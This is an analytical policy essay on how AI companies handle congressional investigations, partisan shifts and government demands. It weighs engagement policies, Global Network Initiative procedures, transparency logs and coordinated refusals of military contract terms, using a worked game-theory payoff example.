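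Other inquiries are less certain. WilmerHale expects questions about the ballroom gifts, how companies test their models, and whether the Pentagon's relationships with frontier developers influenced its purchases. Morrison Foerster adds data centers' energy costs and government financial support for particular industries, which could include the Intel stake. Several committees may investigate the same subject at once. WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) warns that chairs may compete with each other, so a company that satisfies one committee may still hear from another.

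Law firms sell help with investigations, so they have a reason to make the threat sound large. WilmerHale also represents Anthropic against the Pentagon. Three Latham & Watkins partners gave much the same warning in *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny* (Siskel, McQuaid and Le, 2026). Some Democrats want to limit the time they spend on investigations. Representative Tom Suozzi told the Associated Press that the party should spend 75% of its time on the cost of living and 25% on accountability, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

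### How a meeting, a gift or a promise becomes evidence

An investigator usually starts with a timeline. Suppose a company gave money to a president's project in March, its chief executive visited the White House in April, and officials granted its export licence in May. The dates alone prove very little, because companies awaiting a licensing decision have good reasons to talk to officials. But a committee can use them to decide which emails to request. If someone at the company wrote that the gift would help with the licence, the timeline becomes much stronger evidence. If the emails contain only technical arguments about the chips, they may clear the company.

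A congressional committee can investigate a company without proving a crime. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an official who merely arranges a meeting for a donor hasn't performed the kind of official act that bribery law covers. Conduct that prosecutors can't charge can still embarrass a company at a hearing or lead Congress to change the law.

Companies may also be easier targets than the administration. Officials can claim executive privilege, which protects some of the president's confidential communications, and fight over it in court for years. A company generally can't claim that privilege for its own records, so a committee may ask the company what officials told it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they hand over will become public, and notes that committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney–client privilege.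 State attorneys general can then use a committee's report as a guide. Democrats took the attorney general's office from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas in November.

Voluntary commitments can become evidence against the companies that make them. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers, which consumer protection law forbids even if the promise itself was unenforceable. WilmerHale therefore advises AI companies to think carefully before making commitments and to check that these match their statements to Congress and regulators. Lawmakers already make such comparisons. In October senior Democrats accused technology companies of "backsliding" on election safeguards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

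Lawmakers can also ask who wrote the September accord on "Super Intelligence." Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg began the discussions behind it and circulated language that ended up in the text. The accord relies on safeguards that companies run themselves, with outside audits and oversight by their boards. Supporters will see Zuckerberg's role as a company taking responsibility before the law required it, while critics will see a company that helped write its own rules when Congress was considering stricter ones.

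Even leniency can cause trouble later. WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) points out that when an agency stops enforcing a rule, congressional committees may step in. A company that asked officials for leniency may then have to explain the request in public.

Good committee investigations could find out what outsiders currently can't: what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6 after talking to officials, what Commerce wanted from Anthropic before Lutnick said the company had "done what we asked", and whether industry removed public incident reporting from the June framework. The answers might help the companies as easily as hurt them.

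The danger is that committees will treat all contact with the administration as suspect. Covington's *Lawyer Up* (2026) tells organisations that merely seem aligned with Republicans or Trump to expect attention. If Democrats chose targets for their political support rather than for anything the targets received, that would be close to what Judge Lin found officials had done to Anthropic. It would also discourage useful contact, because an engineer who expects to read her emails aloud at a hearing will be slower to tell government testers about a strange result. Committees could limit the damage by starting with gifts and individual deals and leaving routine safety testing alone unless they had a specific reason to examine it.

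### Is switching sides the default at work?

A defender of productive engagement can welcome most of these moves. If companies should work with whoever governs, they should get to know the people who are about to run Congress, and the companies that don't adjust are the ones to worry about. By this argument, hiring a Clyburn aide in October is no more sinister than hiring a Trump aide in 2024, and Democratic chairs will write better laws if they understand the technology.

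In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued against visibly switching political sides. He was writing mainly about policy organisations that had rushed to sound Republican after Trump's return, and he thought doing so would hurt them with both parties.

When a group that spent years asking for regulation suddenly talks about beating China, the new governing party's staff recognize that it is trying to win their favor. More people try this in a government's first months than at any other time. The group, which used to look like a fairly neutral expert, now looks like a clumsy political player.

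When groups switch their allegiance to the party in power, the party they leave remembers. The switch only convinces people if the groups give something up for it, usually goodwill on the other side. Leicht thought the most likely outcome was that converts would fail to influence Republicans but seem Republican enough for Democrats to reject them too. He also warned that groups would stop developing good ideas that had no chance in the current Congress, and would then have little to offer the next one. He noted that Republicans might well lose the midterms, which they did.

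His argument only partly applies to companies. An advocacy group has little to offer except its credibility, while an AI company has models, jobs and money. A Democratic chair who finds Meta's new friendliness ridiculous still has to deal with Meta. Switching sides probably hurts a company least when it wants a contract or a permit, and most when it gives advice that officials can't easily check, such as a claim that a proposed test would be impossible to run.

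There is little evidence yet of the double penalty. Demand Progress' *Investigate and break up Meta* (2026), a petition from a progressive group, cites Meta's gifts to Trump's inauguration and ballroom. But those gifts were part of the earlier alignment with Trump, not the later switch, and the petition's main complaint is that Meta suspended progressive accounts. Trump doesn't seem to have punished any AI company for courting Democrats. It will be easier to judge once committees have chosen their targets. If they pursue Meta and SpaceX as hard as companies that hired no Democrats, the new hires gave little protection.

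The two views are compatible if a company can change whom it talks to without changing what it says. OpenAI's record raises doubts about whether it has done this. In May 2023, under Biden, Sam Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025, under Trump, he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". On November 1, 2026, with Democrats expected to win the House two days later, VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI was planning a "more aggressive congressional drive" for mandatory safeguards. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, because the government can require safeguards without requiring a licence. But each position suited the people who held power or were expected to gain it.

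OpenAI has an innocent explanation for the latest change. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the urgency was a response to rapidly advancing capabilities, and the company began preparing its proposals in August, the same month it said it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The timing fits both explanations. If Congress wrote a bill with binding safeguards, Trump threatened to veto it, and OpenAI still supported it in public, that would be strong evidence that the company meant what it said.

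Companies that kept the same policy positions under both parties have an easier time when power changes hands. Anthropic asked for strict chip controls under Biden and under Trump, so Democrats who agree with it have no reason to suspect that it changed its view to suit them. This consistency hurt the company while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and it may not win much goodwill from Democrats who distrust the whole industry.

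### When the White House and Congress want opposite things

From January, companies will often get conflicting answers from the president and Congress. Trump lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue, while Jeffries wants to investigate those sales. Companies can't settle such a disagreement with Altman's argument from democratic legitimacy, because voters elected both sides, and Congress doesn't outrank the president because its election was more recent.

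The law settles part of what a company should do when the president and Congress disagree. The company must obey statutes even if the president dislikes them, and lawful presidential orders even if a committee chair objects. If Trump vetoes a bill and Congress does not override him, the law stays the same and Nvidia may keep selling under its licences. A request from either side is not legally binding, although a company may have good reasons to agree to it.

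Secrecy will be harder. Companies that attended the August briefing on the administration's framework weren't allowed to copy it. A committee could subpoena the notes that employees wrote afterwards, and the White House could tell the companies to keep them confidential. The accounting firm Mazars faced a similar conflict in 2019, when House Democrats subpoenaed its records on Trump, then president, and he sued to block the subpoena. Mazars took no side and said it would do what the courts decided. An AI company could likewise warn the White House before handing over its notes, give officials time to go to court, and comply with the subpoena unless a judge told it not to. (Classified material would need separate handling.) This would keep the company out of the fight but might not produce answers quickly. The Mazars dispute took more than three years to end, and by then Trump had left office.

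Where the law leaves it a choice, a company should give both parties the same position and facts. A company that tells the White House a testing rule would make it lose the race with China, but tells Congress it welcomes the rule, is misleading at least one of them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to keep one record of the facts, partly because lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime. Publishing its position would make it harder for a company to change that position for each audience, and would let each party see that it hadn't been singled out.

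The president can hurt a company much faster than Congress can. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market in a day, while a congressional committee needs weeks to organise before it can send a subpoena. A company that only tries to avoid the most immediate threat will therefore side with the White House most of the time, even if it tells Democrats that it works with everyone.

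## What limits on engagement could a company set in advance?

A company that waits for a threat before deciding what it will refuse has to decide in a hurry, with a lot to lose. It could instead choose in advance among three broad policies for responding to any administration.

A company that engages unconditionally does anything legal that officials ask. One that engages with published conditions works with officials just as readily, but announces in advance what terms it needs and which uses it won't supply. A company could also deal with the government only through formal legal channels. It would comment on draft rules, apply for permits, bid in open tenders, obey binding orders and go to court, but hold no private meetings and sign no voluntary agreements.

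### Five requests from an administration

The table applies each policy to five requests that a company could legally refuse.

| Request | Unconditional engagement | Published conditions | Formal channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on grid rules | Advises in private and in public | Does the same, and publishes what it recommended | Files a public comment |
| Access to test an unreleased model | Hands the model over on officials' terms | Hands it over if written terms say who tests it, for how long and what the company may disclose | Declines until a law requires it |
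| A contract allowing any lawful use | Signs | Signs if the contract excludes the uses it has ruled out | Bids on its standard terms and loses if officials insist on theirs |
| A donation to a president's project | Gives | Declines, because it gives to no president's projects | Declines |
| A change to how a model answers political questions | Makes the change | Fixes errors it would fix for anyone, publishes the request and won't favour a side | Makes the change only if a valid order or an existing contract requires it |

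The policies barely differ on grid rules. FERC, the federal energy regulator, forbids private lobbying in contested cases, so even a company that works closely with the government has to put much of its argument on the public record. A company that avoids private meetings can't explain a problem to the Energy Department before a proposal exists, but it still benefits from any general rule that other companies win.

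The formal policy does worst on testing. No federal law yet requires developers to hand over models before release, so a company following this policy would release its models before government testers had seen them. Those testers found the attack on ChatGPT Agent, and a company that had turned them away would have had to hope that someone else friendly found it before an attacker did. A company that cooperates unconditionally gets its model tested, but it has no agreed terms to cite if a 30-day review stretches to 90 days. Published conditions would give it some, though they might cause a delay. Officials wouldn't let companies copy the June framework, so a company that insisted on written terms might have been unable to proceed. It could make an exception for emergencies, in which it cooperates at once, writes its own record of what officials asked for and requires written terms within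 a month.

Of the five, the contract is where a company stands to lose the most. A company that signs gets the revenue and shares responsibility for uses it may never hear about. One that insists on exceptions could lose the contract and then face retaliation, as Anthropic did. A company that sticks to formal channels would probably lose the contract too, but more quietly, because it would have no private negotiation that could break down. It would also have no chance to talk officials into limits, as OpenAI partly did on surveillance.

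A company loses much less by refusing to donate. An official may resent the refusal, but a company that gives nothing to any president's inauguration, ballroom or library can truthfully tell him that it will refuse his opponents too. It may still stand out if all its rivals give, and nobody has measured how much that would hurt it.

Officials' complaints about a model's political answers are sometimes valid, as they were about Google's image generator, and a company that responds only to formal orders would be the last to hear them. A company that engages without conditions would have to adjust its model after each change of president, and its customers would notice. A company with published conditions could ask officials for examples and test the model on the same questions with the parties swapped. If the model treated the parties differently, the company would have a bug to fix, regardless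 of who reported it. Otherwise, it could publish the results and leave the model unchanged.

### Rules that already exist

Companies wouldn't have to write their conditions from scratch. Since 2008, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has brought technology companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics to deal with government demands that threaten free expression or privacy. Its list of members due for assessment in the latest round includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

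The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* tell a member that receives a demand for censorship or user data to ask for it in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the responsible official. If the law allows a spoken demand, as it may in an emergency, the company should keep its own record. It should read the demand narrowly, ask officials to clarify or change it if it looks too broad, and in suitable cases challenge it in court. A senior manager has to oversee and approve the procedures. Companies should also plan for demands that officials send through third parties to avoid legal procedure, which would cover a request from a president's friend.

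In a rule that works much like a red line, GNI bars members from entering voluntary agreements that would require them to limit users' expression or privacy in ways that conflict with its principles. New members have three years to get out of any such agreements they've already made.

The guidelines predate today's AI models, so the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has extended them. The *GNI Framework in AI* asks companies to document government interventions in AI services, judge whether they are lawful, legitimate and necessary, and oppose disproportionate ones. The *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) counts procurement and informal influence as interventions, so it would cover both the "any lawful use" contract and an official's phone call about a model's political answers. The guidelines are little help with grid advice or a ballroom donation, which don't directly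 affect anyone's expression or privacy.

GNI builds on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which aren't legally binding, companies should respect human rights whether or not governments do, and check whether their products contribute to harm or customers use them to cause it. A company that finds such harm should use its leverage over the customer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. When national law conflicts with human rights, the company should obey the law but honour the rights as far as it can.

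This is hard for a military supplier to do. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, so it couldn't have checked for harm after the sale. Before signing a contract, a developer that took the principles seriously would have to either negotiate a way to learn about misuse, or prohibit the worst uses in the contract and accept that it might never know whether officials complied.

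### How well the rules have worked

GNI's clearest success is probably the transparency report, in which a company publishes how many demands it gets from governments. Google published the first in 2010 and named its commitment to GNI as one reason, according to *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026). Many technology companies now publish these reports, which requires them to track demands carefully. Ross describes one company that changed how it collects and keeps user data partly because it could see governments asking for more.

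It's harder to show that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has changed what governments ask for. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, GNI concedes that principled companies and coordinated advocacy may not improve government demands. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) describes a report that found that many big technology companies were largely continuing with "business as usual" on human rights, though the report covers much more than their dealings with governments.

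Enforcement is slow and mostly private. Independent assessors examine each member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) every two to three years, and GNI's board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow the principles "with improvement over time". GNI's *Assessment FAQ* says the board can't determine whether a company properly handled each of thousands of yearly requests. Public reports combine the cases and leave most of them anonymous, so an outsider usually can't tell which company gave in to which government. A company that falls short must write a plan to fix the problem. If it still doesn't comply, the board can put it under special review, initially for 120 days, and eventually expel it. The White House held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days, so an assessment would have come far too late to affect the outcome.

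Secret demands are a worse problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped write GNI's principles, resigned in 2013 after leaks about National Security Agency surveillance. EFF no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover what the government was secretly making companies do. The same doubt applies to AI reviews that rest on a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. GNI's assessors are supposed to report when a company has withheld information they needed, so the board at least knows something is missing.

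### Logs, boards and lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish transparency reports, but Ross notes that these reports don't seem to cover government attempts to change training data or guardrails. They also mostly leave out informal contact. If an official flags a post and the platform removes it under its own rules, the report usually doesn't count that as a government demand.

A useful log for an AI company would record each substantive request with its date, the office that made it, what the office wanted and what the company did. The company could publish entries after ninety days and leave out classified details. A log like that would have shown outsiders which changes to GPT-5.6 officials had asked for. Federal lobbying disclosures name the agencies a company contacted and the subjects it raised each quarter, but not individual meetings. The European Commission has published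 its commissioners' meetings with lobbyists since 2014, so logging meetings is at least practical.

The drawback of a log is that people will leave out what they want to hide. Officials might avoid it by phoning a board member or an outside lawyer. Gag orders will also leave gaps. GNI's guidelines require a confidential channel for employees to report violations. A company that kept a log would need one too, because its staff are most likely to notice a missing entry.

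Political money needs different controls. American law doesn't generally require a company's board to approve political spending, whereas British companies need their shareholders' approval for political donations above £5,000 a year. A board could adopt a rule that directors vote on each gift and that the company publishes the amount within days. The definition of a gift matters, because a rule limited to candidates and parties would not have covered donations for the White House ballroom, which went to a nonprofit trust.

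Even a well-written rule wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's president from giving his own money to a super PAC. A company can't easily forbid such gifts, but it can ask top executives to tell the board about large ones beforehand. Board approval is also a weaker check at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. Board approval would work best where independent directors could refuse a chief executive without losing their seats.

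Courts are the strongest check when a company can use them. In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over orders that forbade it to tell customers about searches of their data. The next year the department issued guidance that limited such orders, generally to a year or less, and Microsoft dropped the case. Yahoo challenged surveillance orders before a secret court in 2008 and lost, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. Most of the documents in that case stayed secret until 2014. GNI doesn't expect members to fight every demand. It suggests weighing the severity of the case, the cost, the chance of winning and whether the demand is part of a larger trend.

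A company also has a good practical reason to ask for demands in writing, even when it expects to say yes, because it would need something to challenge if it later sued.

### Why one company's refusal is weak

A company can follow all these procedures and still fail to prevent a use it objects to if a rival supplies the government instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies can each insist on a limit in a contract or agree to work without it. The contract is worth 6, and they split it if they take the same position. Keeping the limit is worth another 4 to each company, but officials will accept it only if both insist. A company that insists alone gets nothing and loses 2 to retaliation.

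| | Rival insists on the limit | Rival accepts without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company insists** | Company 7, rival 7 | Company −2, rival 6 |
| **Company accepts** | Company 6, rival −2 | Company 3, rival 3 |

Both companies do best if both insist, but each will insist only if it trusts the other to do the same. If *q* is the chance that the rival insists, the average payoff is 7*q* − 2(1 − *q*) for insisting and 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*) for accepting, so insisting is better only when *q* is above about 83%. If there are two rivals who decide independently and either could break the limit, the company has to be about 91% sure that each will insist, assuming the payoffs stay the same.

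A limit that the companies announce together, before any contract is on offer, could raise that confidence. It won't help if each company values the limit at less than 3, because each then does better by accepting the contract whatever its rival does. The example also assumes that officials give in when every supplier insists on the limit, although they could try to compel a supplier under the Defense Production Act.

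In February 2026 the companies had no such agreement, although workers at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI asked their employers to back Anthropic's refusal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). OpenAI kept some limits in its own contract, so the real choice was less stark than the one in the table. But once OpenAI had signed, the Pentagon no longer needed to settle with Anthropic.

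### What the court briefs show

Other companies and their staff did more for Anthropic once the dispute reached court. Microsoft (2026) filed a brief on March 10 that asked the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts. The Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but its contractors no time, so Microsoft would have had to rebuild products at once. The brief warned that if officials could use such a designation in a contract dispute, every supplier would have to plan for it.

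Microsoft also stated its own limits, saying that AI shouldn't conduct domestic mass surveillance or "start a war without human control". The first matches Anthropic's exception, but the second is much narrower. A weapon that chose its own targets in a war people had already started would break Anthropic's limit but not Microsoft's. Microsoft didn't say it would turn down a contract that lacked either limit, and it mainly wanted time for a negotiated settlement. It was also protecting its business, since it sells products built on Claude.

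More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed another brief (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). By March 23, nearly 50 had signed (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). The signers argued that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and gone to another AI company, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI's risks. They also supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But they signed in a personal capacity, and Lima-Strong and Hendrix's survey lists no brief from Google or OpenAI itself.

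So the briefs are good evidence that the industry dislikes retaliation, but much weaker evidence that companies would keep to the same limits. A rival can defend Anthropic's right to refuse and still take the contract. Such support is still useful. If companies could promise each other enough legal and public help to offset the harm from retaliation, the −2 in the table would become 0, and a company would need to be only 75% sure that its rival would keep to the limits too.

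### Can competitors agree to refuse?

Antitrust law may restrict a joint refusal. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C. who jointly refused new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said they were making a political point, but the court treated the boycott as illegal price-fixing. AI companies could reply that a ban on mass surveillance wouldn't raise their prices. Still, rivals who agree not to sell to a customer except on certain terms take a serious legal risk, especially when the customer is the government that enforces antitrust law.

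Companies have safer ways to cooperate. They can generally lobby and sue together. In 2013 Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn asked the secret surveillance court to let them publish more about the demands they received, and in January 2014 the government agreed to let companies report the number of demands in broad ranges. Each company can also publish its own limits and decide alone whether to keep them. A group like the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can discuss shared standards with lawyers present. GNI sends assessment materials to its antitrust lawyers before its board sees them.

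Congress could solve the problem more completely by writing a limit into law, because then no supplier could win a contract by dropping it. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, took Anthropic's case as a warning of what can happen without "universally agreed redlines". Until such a law passes, a common industry limit only works if companies join voluntarily, but xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without exceptions.

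### Do fixed limits cause fights?

Officials may take a published limit as a challenge, and the company loses face if it later compromises. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. After that, almost any compromise, even a sensible one, would have looked like giving in.

The limits had caused little trouble until officials asked for new terms. Announcing limits early lets a customer choose another supplier before it depends on the product, which is cheaper for everybody than replacing a model that contractors have built into their systems. A company can further reduce conflict by applying the same limits to every government, keeping the list short, and reviewing it on a fixed date so that it can change a limit without appearing to give in.

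A company could avoid conflict over its limits by keeping them vague, but then they won't bind anyone. In its brief, Microsoft says AI should focus on "lawful and appropriately guarded use cases", which almost any contract would satisfy. GNI's standard of good faith is also vague, but its procedures are more precise. An auditor can check whether a company has a signed request on file even when nobody can agree on what counts as good faith. It seems sensible for a company to write exact limits for the few uses it will always refuse and rely on procedure for everything else, since nobody can foresee every request.

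The digital rights group Access Now and several allies raised a different problem in a brief that supported neither side. They argued that the Pentagon was already using Claude unlawfully, because people had too little time to check the targets Claude selected. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered that use, since a human was still involved. A short list of forbidden uses can make every other use look acceptable, so a company should say that it hasn't approved the rest and will still review the serious cases.

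Companies can also rewrite their own limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A company that wanted others to trust its limits could promise six months' public notice before loosening one, and require a vote of its independent directors. It could still loosen the limit, but staff, customers and rivals would have time to object, and an administration that demanded a concession within days couldn't get one unless the company broke a public promise.
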